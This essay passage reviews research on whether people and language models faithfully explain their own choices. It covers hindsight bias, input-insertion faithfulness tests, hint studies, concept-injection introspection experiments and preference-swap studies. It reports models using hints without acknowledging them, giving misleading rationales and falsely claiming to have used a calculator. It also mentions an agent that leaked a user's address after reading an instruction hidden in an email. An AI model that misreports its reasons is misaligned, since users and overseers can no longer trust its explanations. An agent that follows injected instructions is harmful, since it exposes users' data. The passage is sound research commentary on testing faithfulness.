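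Motive probably plays some part. The managers who remembered their past performance as better than it was had precise rankings to recall, and expecting to do well doesn't obviously explain their error.

### Imagining another ending

Telling people about hindsight bias does little to prevent it. *I knew it all along* describes a 1977 experiment in which Fischhoff explained the bias to participants and instructed them to avoid it, but they still showed it. One would expect this if they had already reinterpreted the facts, because a warning doesn't identify which facts they reinterpreted.

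Asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently works better at reducing hindsight bias. Slovic and Fischhoff found that people showed less of the bias when they explained how an experiment could have produced the opposite result. Arkes and colleagues (1988) had neuropsychologists read a patient's history and estimate the probabilities of three diagnoses. Some were first told which diagnosis was supposedly correct. Of this group, those who also had to write down a reason for each diagnosis showed less hindsight bias than those who didn't.

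But asking people to imagine too many alternative outcomes can increase hindsight bias. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) gave people the story of the Gurkha war and asked them to list either two or ten ways it could have ended differently. People found it easy to list two but hard to list ten. Those asked for ten apparently took the difficulty as a sign that no other ending had been likely, and showed more bias. So Ruth's friend would do better to ask her for one or two ways the firm might have survived than for a long list.

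Even if the exercise lowers an estimate, the new estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. Someone who now gives the collapse a 90% chance might come down to 50% after imagining a rescue by a new investor. That is closer to the 25% she wrote at the time, but someone whose original forecast was 90% might come down just as much. Researchers can tell whether accuracy improved only by comparing the answers with a record of the original forecasts or with the answers of people who don't know the outcome.

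A similar remedy may reduce outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and others in which drawing attention to a decision-maker's intentions before asking for a judgment reduced the effect of the outcome. This suggests that someone reviewing her own decision could write down what she knew and what she was trying to achieve before she thinks about how it went.

### From judgments to reasons

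Most of these experiments measure judgments of how likely an outcome seemed or how good a decision was, rather than explanations of why someone made it. Ruth could wrongly remember giving the firm even odds, think her decision was foolish, and still be right that she took the job because of the team.

Some of the research measures how people explain outcomes, which is not quite the same as how they explain their own decisions. Fischhoff's students rated what had determined the outcome of a war. In studies of self-serving attribution, people say what caused their results, so these studies are more relevant to explanations like "the firm failed because the investors panicked" than to ones like "I took the job because the work was interesting".

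Baron and Hershey came closer in two of their experiments. They listed considerations for and against a decision, such as the risk that an operation would kill the patient, and asked students how important each one was. When a doctor decided to operate and the operation succeeded, students gave more weight to the considerations in favour of operating, relative to those against, than when it failed. The same thing happened with gambles that the person had taken. It didn't happen when the patient made the decision to operate, or in cases about whether to carry out a test, and Baron and Hershey couldn't explain why. The students were rating how much each consideration ought to count in someone else's decision, not reporting what had influenced their own decisions.

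In the replication by Aiyer and colleagues, people rated the decision to operate and then briefly explained their own rating. Random assignment shows that the result of the operation affected the ratings, but only 116 of 705 people (16.5%) gave it as a reason. The result changed the average rating by 1.1 points, and no single rating could change by more than 6, so it must have affected at least 18% of people. If it changed the ratings of those it affected by 2 points on average, it affected more than half. The result therefore probably influenced many people who didn't mention it. Their explanations weren't necessarily false, since they could have had other reasons too, and some may have been justifying their rating instead of describing how they reached it.

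In Fischhoff's third experiment, most students wrote down reasons for their estimates. He couldn't find a workable way to analyse what they said, so he only counted the reasons, and found that students who knew an ending gave more of them. He suggested that knowing what happened may help people to see where to look for reasons and what to accept as one. If the same is true of personal decisions, Ruth will find it easier to explain her choice now than she would have on the Friday night, but that ease won't be evidence that she is right.

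The collapse has therefore probably distorted Ruth's view of how risky the job looked and how well she chose. It may also have changed which of her reasons come to mind, since a risk that came true is easier to think of than one that didn't. None of these experiments tests the further inference that it changed what she believes her reasons were.

A researcher could test whether learning the outcome distorts people's explanations by having them make a real choice, such as which of two start-ups to invest in, and then telling them at random that it had gone well or badly. She would ask everyone whether a particular factor, such as the size of the possible profit, had influenced their choice. The result came after the choice, so it can't have affected what influenced them, and the true share of people swayed by the profit should be about the same in both groups. If 60% of those who heard good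 news said the profit had influenced them, but only 40% of those who heard bad news did, the error rates in the two groups would have to add up to at least 20 percentage points. With groups of equal size, at least 10% of all the answers would be wrong, whatever the true share was. The question would have to name the factor, because if the researcher just asked people why they made their choice, the two groups could mention different reasons and all be telling the truth.

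## Language models: changing the input to test the stated reason

A researcher can give a language model the same choice again in a different order, but can't go back to Monday and have the insurer's letter reach Ruth first. Suppose the researcher gives a model the two job offers, with the small firm's listed first, and it recommends the small firm. She can then give it the same text in a new conversation, with the offers in the opposite order. The model keeps nothing from the first conversation, so it starts from the same point. If it now recommends the insurer, the order made the difference, and an explanation that mentioned only the team and the walk left out a cause.

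Models usually pick each word partly at random, but a researcher can make a model always choose the most probable word. Two runs that differ only in the order then show whether the order decided that answer. The probability of necessity is therefore either 0 or 1, whereas the experiment with job applicants could only place it between one third and one. If the model still picks words partly at random, repeated runs again give only a range for the probability of necessity for any single answer.

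A model can explain its answer beforehand, in a chain of thought, or afterwards, when the user asks. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two senses of faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness means that the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, and either kind of explanation can have it. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the explanation, so only a chain of thought can have it.

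Researchers can test explanatory faithfulness by changing the input. But when a model writes a chain of thought, the change can affect the answer by altering that explanation. Listing the insurer first might lead the model to start by writing about the salary, and the rest of its reasoning might follow from that. The chain of thought would then have helped to produce the answer without mentioning that the order influenced it.

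### One inserted word

Pepa Atanasova and colleagues proposed a simple version of the test in 2023:

1. Give the model a question and record its answer.
2. Insert a word into the question, run the model again in a new conversation, and record the new answer and explanation.
3. If the answer changed, check whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. If it doesn't, count it as unfaithful.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-72B, an open model. The model had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or left it open. In the first example, a teacher was warning her students to behave in a museum, and the second sentence was that she wanted them to enjoy the trip. The model answered that this was left open. When the researchers changed "enjoy"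 to "exultantly enjoy", the model switched its answer to contradiction and explained that being told to keep quiet doesn't fit with exultant enjoyment. This explanation passes the test because it mentions the added word.

In the second example, an older man was sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building. The question was whether the man was outdoors. The model gave a 99.8% probability to "left open", and its explanation was that he could be sweeping inside. After the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", the model gave 93.8% to "implied", and its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. The second explanation didn't include the word "greyish", and a reader who saw only that explanation would have no reason to doubt it.

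A model can always pass this test by repeating the whole question in its explanation, because the explanation will then include the inserted word. A useful explanation also has to leave out words that made no difference.

### Scoring many insertions

Suppose a researcher makes 100 insertions, of which 20 change the answer.

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
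| Answer changed | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Answer stayed the same | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Atanasova's test uses only the top row, where the explanations mention 75% of the words that mattered. But they also mention half of the words that didn't. Siegel and colleagues' measure is the correlation between changing the answer and appearing in the explanation:

(15 × 40 − 5 × 40) / √(20 × 80 × 55 × 45) = 0.20.

It would be 1 if the explanations mentioned exactly the words that mattered, and 0 if they were no more likely to mention words that mattered than words that didn't.

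The difference showed up in Siegel and colleagues' tests of Llama 2, a family of open models from 2023. When the largest one explained its answers afterwards, it mentioned 76% of the inserted words that had changed its answers to multiple-choice questions, and 71% of those that had changed its answers about pairs of sentences. So the explanations for the multiple-choice questions looked slightly better. But they were wordy and mentioned most inserted words whether or not they mattered, and their correlation was only 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the sentence pairs. (These correlations used the size of the shift in the model's probabilities instead of a simple yes or no.)

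Which kind of explanation was more faithful varied by task. On the sentence pairs, all three sizes of Llama 2 gave more faithful explanations after answering than before. The reverse was true on a task of identifying which of two sentences defies common sense.

The correlation has a drawback of its own, which is that it depends on how often insertions matter. Write h for the share of influential words that explanations mention, f for the share of uninfluential words that they mention, and k for the number of influential words divided by the number of uninfluential ones. Then Siegel and colleagues show that the correlation is

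√k (h − f) / √((hk + f)((1 − h)k + 1 − f)).

In the example, h is 0.75, f is 0.5 and k is 0.25. For one model and task in their study, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer. At that rate, the same h and f would give a correlation of 0.06 instead of 0.20, even though the explanations would distinguish the two kinds of word equally well. A low score can therefore mean that the researcher inserted words that rarely change the answer.

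Their alternative is to ask for explanations of several lengths and measure how h and f rise together as the model writes more. The score runs from 0.5, for explanations that give no information about which words mattered, to 1. With a single length, the score is (1 + h − f)/2, or 0.625 in the example, no matter how rare the influential words are.

On all of these measures, larger models gave more faithful explanations. The comparison covered 75 models and 20,000 insertions for each of three tasks. But the tasks tested common sense, where the real reason for a correct answer will usually sound good. A model that explains these answers faithfully might still leave out a reason its users would disapprove of.

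### Hints that models used without mentioning them

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models cues that pushed them towards a particular answer, and found chains of thought that justified the answer without mentioning the cue. Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran a similar test on reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged only 39% of the hints that had influenced it.

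*Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test and got 74.8% for the same model. It suggests three reasons for the difference: its hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and it used a broader definition of acknowledging a hint. Two of these concern the test rather than the model, so neither figure is a general rate at which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges the hints it uses. But both studies found that it often used a hint without mentioning it.

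Both figures also leave out hints that had no effect, so a model could score 100% by mentioning every hint it saw. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) took into account mentions of cues that had no effect, and still found that reasoning models were significantly better than other models at mentioning the cues that had influenced them.

This kind of test may be getting less useful. It works only when the hint changes the model's answer, which happens less often with newer models. If a model ignores every hint, researchers can't use the test to check its explanations, which may be no more faithful than before.

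### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from a different idea, which is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Their test goes like this:

1. A model reads a short description of, say, a patient, and answers whether the patient has heart disease. It also explains its answer.
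2. The researchers pick another patient from the same data who differs in at most two respects, such as age and blood pressure.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first answer and guesses what the first model will answer about the new patient. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the question about the new patient, which shows whether the guesses were right.

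The score is the share of the predictor's mistakes that the explanation removes, on balance:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% of the time with them, the explanations have removed 9 of its 30 mistakes per hundred predictions, so the score is 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, employment, income, marketing and moral dilemmas. The models' average scores across five predictors ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so every model's explanations helped. They helped most with diabetes (42.8%) and least with moral dilemmas (6.0%). Explanations were randomly placed before or after the answer, so these figures mix the two kinds. The conclusions were the same when the predictors read the models'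 chains of thought instead.

Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations were what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, and explained that with equal numbers on both sides it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. The principle would have kept the car going straight both times, so the model's first choice must have depended on who was in the road.

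In the questions about income, changing a person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changing their race, sex or age made no difference. Models' explanations were not generally most misleading about characteristics such as race and sex, even though appearing impartial matters most there.

#### An observer control for models

A predictor might benefit from any sensible explanation, whoever wrote it. So Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a different family's model that had given the same answer. This is close to the control that Nisbett and Wilson wanted for people.

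| Model family | Score with the model's own explanation | Score with another model's | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, the models' own explanations were better than an outsider's by more than chance would explain. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But an outsider's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit. If predictors were wrong about 30% of the time without any explanation, a 3-point advantage is about one more correct guess per hundred. So these explanations are useful mostly because of knowledge that another model also has, such as which symptoms usually point to heart disease. Experiments on the model's internals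 are needed to test whether the small remainder comes from the process that produced the answer.

#### Good predictions from a wrong explanation

An explanation can also predict well without describing how the model decided. Suppose a model always recommends the job with the higher salary but explains that it prefers large companies. If large companies nearly always pay more, an observer who believes this explanation will still predict most of the model's recommendations. Only a large company that pays badly will expose the mistake. Mayne and colleagues took their questions from real data to keep them realistic, but such attributes tend to be correlated in real data, so cases that would expose a wrong explanation may be rare. The decision weights that researchers fit to people's choices have the same limitation.

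#### Human readers

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with older models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. The models answered yes-or-no questions that need some general knowledge, and explained their answers either beforehand, in a chain of thought, or afterwards. When the predictor was another model, explanations written before the answer had no advantage over those written afterwards. Chains of thought raised a weaker predictor's accuracy by 30 percentage points on average, and explanations written afterwards raised it by 32. For a stronger predictor, the gains were 15 and 16 points. Predictors could also say that they had too little information to predict, so part of the gain may have come from guessing more often.

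Human readers gained much less. Twenty-eight people predicted GPT-4's answers, first without an explanation and then with one. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Despite this small gain, their average confidence rose considerably, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though some of that may have come from looking at the question a second time. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that the model would call police work dangerous and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

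### Asking which edit would change the answer

If a model knows why it gave an answer, it should know what would have changed that answer. This is Ruth's "if only", except that a researcher can check it. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had models classify film reviews as positive or negative, and pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other. They then asked each model to edit the text as little as possible so that its own answer would change, and gave the edited text back to the same model. Each edit is an explanation given after the answer.

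They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from about 1 billion to just over 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger models were much better at changing their own answers, and the share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. That trend can't continue for long, because the roughly six doublings from 1 to 70 billion already account for more than 70 points. The edits stayed close to the original text, so the models weren't succeeding by writing a new review.

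This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. Changing "a wonderful film" to "a dreadful film" would change any competent reader's answer, so a model could suggest that edit from a general theory of what makes reviews positive, without knowing how it reaches its own answers. Larger models are better readers, which might explain most of the trend. Researchers could measure how much of the success depends on self-knowledge by having a different model of the same size write the edits.

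One result suggests that an explanation can look better without being more faithful. When Kalyvas and colleagues had models identify the main reasons for their answers before editing those parts of the text, the edits overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as important but changed the models' answers less often.

### Rewarding a model for naming the cause

Researchers can also use an automatic test of explanations to train models. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues did this with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). They inserted either a random word or a hint, such as a teacher's opinion about the answer, into each question. The model answered the question and then explained its answer. It earned a reward if the explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that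 hadn't. Half of the insertions in the data had changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned them would earn the reward only half the time.

Before training, the correlation between whether an inserted word mattered and whether the explanation mentioned it was near zero. After training on random words, it was 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. On balanced data like these, a correlation of 0.54 means the model was right about whether to mention the word roughly 77% of the time, if it left out words that mattered as often as it mentioned words that didn't. The explanations became shorter, especially where the model didn't mention the inserted word, but they didn't copy more of the question.

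Cheah and colleagues also trained copies of the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The correlation between these replies and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama, and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But when these copies explained their answers, they still didn't mention the inserted words that had changed those answers. So a model that leaves a cause out of its explanation may still be able to identify it when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson's students were also more willing to accept that the word pairs had influenced them than to bring it up themselves.

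There are three reasons to be careful with these results. For hints, the paper reports the same scores for both training methods (0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen), which suggests that one set was copied by mistake. The rewards also depended on what had changed the model's answers before training. Finally, Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that training may have changed the answers themselves so that they fit the old records, which could explain part of the improvement.

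The third reason is that the models may have learned which sorts of words tend to sway them without learning to detect what happened in a given case. They would still be relying on a theory, though a more accurate one than before. For Llama, training on random words did carry over slightly to hints, with a correlation of 0.18, which a theory about adverbs can't easily explain. Training didn't carry over for Qwen, or from hints to random words.

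### Tracing an agent's action through its history

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as email or a search engine and often a stored memory. By the time it acts, its context can contain dozens of possible causes, and a researcher who wants to check its explanation first has to find the real one. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, propose doing so in two stages:

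1. Show the model the history one piece at a time, and after each piece measure how probable the model finds the action it eventually took. A piece that makes the action much more probable is a likely cause.
2. Within that piece, delete each sentence in turn and measure how far the probability falls. Also show the model each sentence alone and measure how probable the action is then. Add the two results to get the sentence's score.

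In one example, a financial assistant had instructions to be extremely frugal. A user reported that he had ignored its advice, bought an expensive laptop and earned $800 with it. When he later asked about a $1,000 chair, the assistant recommended buying it. The method traced the recommendation to the user's report, specifically the sentence about the $800. In another example, an agent leaked a user's address, and the method traced the leak to an instruction hidden in an email.

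The second stage partly deals with overdetermination. If two emails contained the same hidden instruction, deleting either one would make little difference, but each would still score well when shown alone. In the first stage, however, the first email would get nearly all the credit, because the action would already be probable by the time the second appeared.

Qian and colleagues checked the method on only eight histories, all from Llama 3.1 70B. Five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to the action, and about 94% of the time the method's top sentence was one that all five had marked. This shows that the method gives plausible answers, but agreement about a plausible cause also misled Nisbett and Wilson's observers. If an agent had acted for a strange reason, a method that correctly identified it would have scored lower on this test. The deletions are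 better evidence because they measure an effect on the model.

Researchers can compare these results with the agent's own account of its action, though the results alone don't test that account. An agent's chain of thought is part of the history, so the method can score it as a possible cause alongside the emails and memories. If the user asks for an explanation after the action, a researcher could check whether the explanation includes the highest-scoring sentences.

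### Whether these tests suit self-explanations

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that tests based on altering the input don't suit explanations that models give of themselves, partly because a model may answer differently when run twice on the same text. This can seriously distort a score. Suppose the model in the example with 100 insertions changes its answer 5% of the time even when the question is unaltered. Then about five of the 20 changes may have had nothing to do with the inserted word, and an explanation would be right not to mention it. The explanations left out five words, so all of these apparent omissions could be correct.

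But researchers can measure this problem by running the unaltered question many times. Mayne and colleagues did this for two of their models and calculated the score a predictor would get if it always knew the model's most likely answer. For Qwen3 32B, this ceiling was 77.8% and the actual score was 35.6%, so random variation explains about a third of the shortfall from a perfect score. For Gemma 3 27B, the ceiling was 91.0% and the actual score was 34.9%, so random variation explains about a seventh of the shortfall.

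Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that trivial changes, such as removing a comma, can change a model's answer. It's less clear why this counts against the tests. If a comma decided the answer, then the comma was a cause, and an explanation that gives only sensible reasons leaves out something the user would want to know.

This sensitivity makes it harder to identify the cause of a changed answer. "Greyish" may have changed the answer about the man with the broom because of its meaning, or because any extra word in that position would have changed it. In the second case, an explanation can hardly mention "greyish" as a reason. Inserting "large" or "brick" in the same place would help tell these possibilities apart, but Siegel and colleagues' single insertions don't include that comparison.

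A model may also rely on what it learned in training instead of the text in front of it. Models sometimes still classify a review as positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses an opinion. If a model's explanation is that it relied on the word "wonderful", but its answer stays the same without that word, the explanation may be false, or the word may have been one of two sufficient causes, like Ruth's team and her walk. Inserting a word avoids this problem when the answer changes, because the change shows that the word affected the answer. When the answer doesn't change, the inserted word may still have been a backup reason, but the correlation counts any mention of it as a mistake.

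Altered text is often unnatural. Siegel and colleagues had a model rate how natural their insertions were and kept only the top 5%, because many in the top 20% were still very odd. An odd word can still change a model's answer, so it is fair to test whether the explanation mentions it. But the model may mention the word simply because it looks out of place, which would make its explanations seem more faithful than they are for ordinary text. Mayne and colleagues avoid this problem by using real records, but this means changing attributes that tend to go together.

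The objections are good reasons not to judge an explanation from one edit and one run, but most of them are reasons for more runs and better comparisons, and Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend accounting for these sources of error. They also want researchers to pay more attention to whether explanations help people make decisions, for instance by setting out arguments for a doctor to weigh. Such arguments can be useful regardless of what produced them. But when an explanation is supposed to show why the model acted, they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one, so someone still has to test its faithfulness.

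## Language models: whether the explanation draws on the process that made the choice

Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped observers predict its answers slightly better than another model's explanations did. This may be because the model draws on the process that produced its answers when it explains them, or merely because its explanations and answers reflect the same tendencies. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need to know what information the model has when asked about an earlier answer, and sometimes need to change that information.

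### What a model retains of an earlier answer

A language model passes each piece of text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. The model stores numbers computed from these activations and can use them whenever it writes a later word. If a model advises Ruth to take the small firm's job and she asks why in the same conversation, it still has the text of the conversation and the numbers it computed just before it gave the advice, whereas Ruth has much less left of her own thinking on Friday night.

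If a user opens a new conversation and writes, "Yesterday you told me to take the small firm's job. Why?", the model has only that sentence and can guess no better than a stranger. If it were given the whole original conversation in the same form, the same model would compute practically the same numbers again, and its explanation could draw on them. But some services remove the chain of thought once the model has answered, so a later explanation can't draw on that reasoning or the numbers computed from it. If the model picked its words partly at random, the stored numbers may show that both firms were likely recommendations, but not why the random draw favoured one.

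*Latent Introspection* (2026) tested whether a model can use these stored numbers. The experimenters added a pattern representing some concept to the activations of Qwen-32B, an open model, while it processed a first message and reply. They then removed the pattern and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. Because the text of the first exchange was already fixed and the pattern was gone when the model answered, any detection had to rely on the stored numbers. The model could detect such injections, which shows that some information about an earlier state survives and can affect a later answer. This result doesn't show that models use this information when they explain an ordinary choice.

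### What would count as introspective access

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for saying that a model is aware of one of its internal states:

1. Its description of the state is accurate.
2. The description depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
3. This dependence doesn't run through text the model has already written, which anyone could read.
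4. The model registers the state internally before describing it. If researchers push a model towards the word "love", it may write "I am thinking about love" only because that word was the likeliest way to finish the sentence.

Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect evidence for the fourth. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) also requires the observer control, a comparison with outsiders. In one of its tests, a model writes a sentence and judges how much randomness went into its choice of words, and other models make the same judgement from the prompt and the sentence. If the model has access to its own state, its judgement should be more accurate than theirs.

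An explanation of a choice must also identify what affected it, because a model could correctly report that it had been representing "salary" even if salary had no effect on its advice. An explanation therefore shows introspective access if it names what determined the answer, would have named something else if something else had determined it, and is more accurate than any explanation an outsider could give from the same text.

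### How a model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They broke its activations down into features, which are patterns that each respond to something recognizable, and mapped how the features affected one another. The model used two routes at once. One estimated the size of the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "about 92". The other found the last digit, using a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

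When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. This is partly right, because adding 6 and 9 did supply the final 5, but the tracing showed that the model had used two parallel routes rather than working through the digits one at a time.

The researchers point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to add by a separate process, so its explanation need not match how it adds. Nisbett and Wilson made a similar point about people who explain themselves with theories borrowed from their culture. Anyone who saw only "36 + 59 = 95" could have given the model's explanation, so it is not evidence of introspective access.

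The tracing has some experimental support. The same addition feature helped the model complete the year of a journal article, and when the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. But they acknowledge that such maps capture only part of what happens inside a model. Someone who asks "How did you get that?" may also want a way to check the answer, and describing how to carry the 1 is a good reply to that.

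Tracing can also confirm an explanation. When the model found the square root of 0.64 in a chain of thought, the traced steps matched the steps it wrote. But when it had to find the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none.

### Inserting a concept

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, inserted an internal state into a model instead of tracing one that was already there. To make an activation pattern for "bread", for example, he recorded the model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations after similar requests about other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

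A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming it, and then named it correctly. Otherwise, a model injected with the thought of bread, for example, might have started writing about bread and noticed the oddity by reading its own words. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, so its true false-alarm rate was probably below 3%. Injecting thoughts also didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions where the right answer was no.

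The 20% figure comes from the most effective layer and strength of injection, and from a model that had been told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept. Some failures resemble those of the shoppers who denied that position had affected their choice of stockings. For example, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model replied that it detected no injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

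Other researchers have since reproduced the basic result in open models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald injected 821 concepts into a Qwen model and a Llama model. Both models detected a substantial share of the injections and raised no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. But they often named the wrong concept, frequently guessing apples. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying what it is.

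*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on 500 injected concepts, with 100 trials each. Gemma detected 38.2% of the injections on average, but it detected 55 of the concepts at least 90% of the time and 63 of them never. When it detected an injection, it named the concept correctly 47% to 66% of the time, depending on how detectable the concept was. So it both detected and named the concept in roughly 18% to 25% of trials, close to Lindsey's figure. But Gemma did best with vivid things such as garlic and thunderstorms, whereas Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice", so the ability may work differently in different models.

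*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections, but asks whether they represent their own states as states or are only sensitive to irregularities of any kind, which they report when asked. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models can't reliably tell a change to their internal states from a change to their input, which supports the second possibility. Lindsey also considers a mechanism that detects anomalies.

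Such a mechanism would do little to explain choices, because most causes of a choice aren't anomalies. If a model recommended the small firm because its offer came first in the message, there would be no anomaly to detect.

Training can greatly improve detection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* reports that a Qwen model trained for the task detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. But the training may have built a detector for this one task instead of revealing a general ability, so the result is little evidence of what models can do without such training.

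### Disowning a word

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model about an earlier choice:

1. The model reads a sentence and has to say what word comes to mind.
2. The researcher writes the reply for the model, using a random word such as "bread".
3. The researcher asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model usually disowns the word.
4. In another run, the researcher also adds the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations for the sentence, before the reply. The model now disowns the word less often.

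Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and words. Opus 4.1 and the earlier Opus 4 showed the largest effect, though many other models showed it to some extent. Adding the pattern for the forced word had a larger effect than adding the pattern for another word, so the effect didn't come only from disturbing the model. Adding the forced word's pattern after the reply, while the model was being asked the question, had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended on its state before the word appeared, where one would expect a record of what it had been about to say.

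The swapped photographs falsified only the record of people's choices, whereas Lindsey's experiment left the record unchanged and planted something like a false memory in the model. In the altered run, the model wrongly claimed to have chosen the word, which the researcher had still chosen, and this mistake shows that the claim relied on the planted information.

The model also made up an explanation for why the word had come to mind, when the real reason was the injection. So its judgement that the word was its own drew on its earlier state, but its account of why it had said the word didn't. Someone who asks a model for its reasons needs an account of why. Sometimes the model stopped claiming the word as its own after noticing how odd its explanation was, as with "bread" in one example. Lindsey didn't count these cases as disowning the word, which makes the effect look somewhat larger.

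The effect could also arise if the injected pattern changed how the model interpreted the sentence, so that "bread" seemed a natural reply in retrospect. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, but it could do so and still treat the sentence as related to bread. He allows that the model may be recalculating the likely reply from the text, consulting an earlier intention, or doing something in between.

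*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) avoids artificial patterns by swapping stored numbers between real requests. In one test, a model answered a vague request and correctly reported that nobody had written the answer for it. The experimenters then replaced the numbers stored for that request with those from a request about a specific topic, to make the model disown its answer. In the reverse test, they inserted text on a specific topic as the answer to a vague request, and the model correctly disowned the text. Replacing the stored numbers with those from a request that matched the text suppressed this detection. The model was apparently comparing the answer with what it had stored about the request. This does use an earlier state, but an outsider who read the request could make a similar comparison.

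### Telling people and models that they chose the other answer

AI companies often train models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and increasingly use other models as judges too. In a single-author preprint, *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether either kind of judge notices when someone misreports its choice.

Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers. Four times, each person saw the answer they had rejected on the next page, under a heading saying they had selected it, and was asked for a reason. Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). Wu also sorted the written reasons by which answer they drew on.

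| What the person wrote | Swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this wasn't their choice | 18 (9%) |
| A reason based on the answer they had chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| A reason based on the answer on the screen | 42 (21%) |
| Only general praise, such as "Good response" | 71 (35.5%) |

Only the 42 reasons based on the wrong answer are clear cases of people explaining a choice they hadn't made. In one, a participant had chosen between two answers about why people associate Venus with Lucifer. When shown the answer they hadn't chosen, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. More often, people gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they evidently remembered something about it even though they didn't object. Language models first sorted the reasons, and Wu checked the results by hand.

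Eleven people made all 18 objections. Another nine never objected but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, so some people probably stayed silent out of politeness or indifference. Many of the choices may also have been close. People agreed with the preferences already recorded for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

Wu argues that training data based on such judgements is less reliable than companies assume. But people made their choices before the swap, so their failure to notice it doesn't show that the choices were wrong. In a separate experiment, Wu reversed some recorded preferences before using them to train reward models, which learn to score answers the way people would. Reversing 10% of the preferences lowered one reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing about 16% halved the average gap between that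 model's scores for better and worse answers, while for a larger model it took 33% to halve the gap. Wrong preferences would therefore be hard to spot, but the experiment can't show how common they are.

#### Fifteen models

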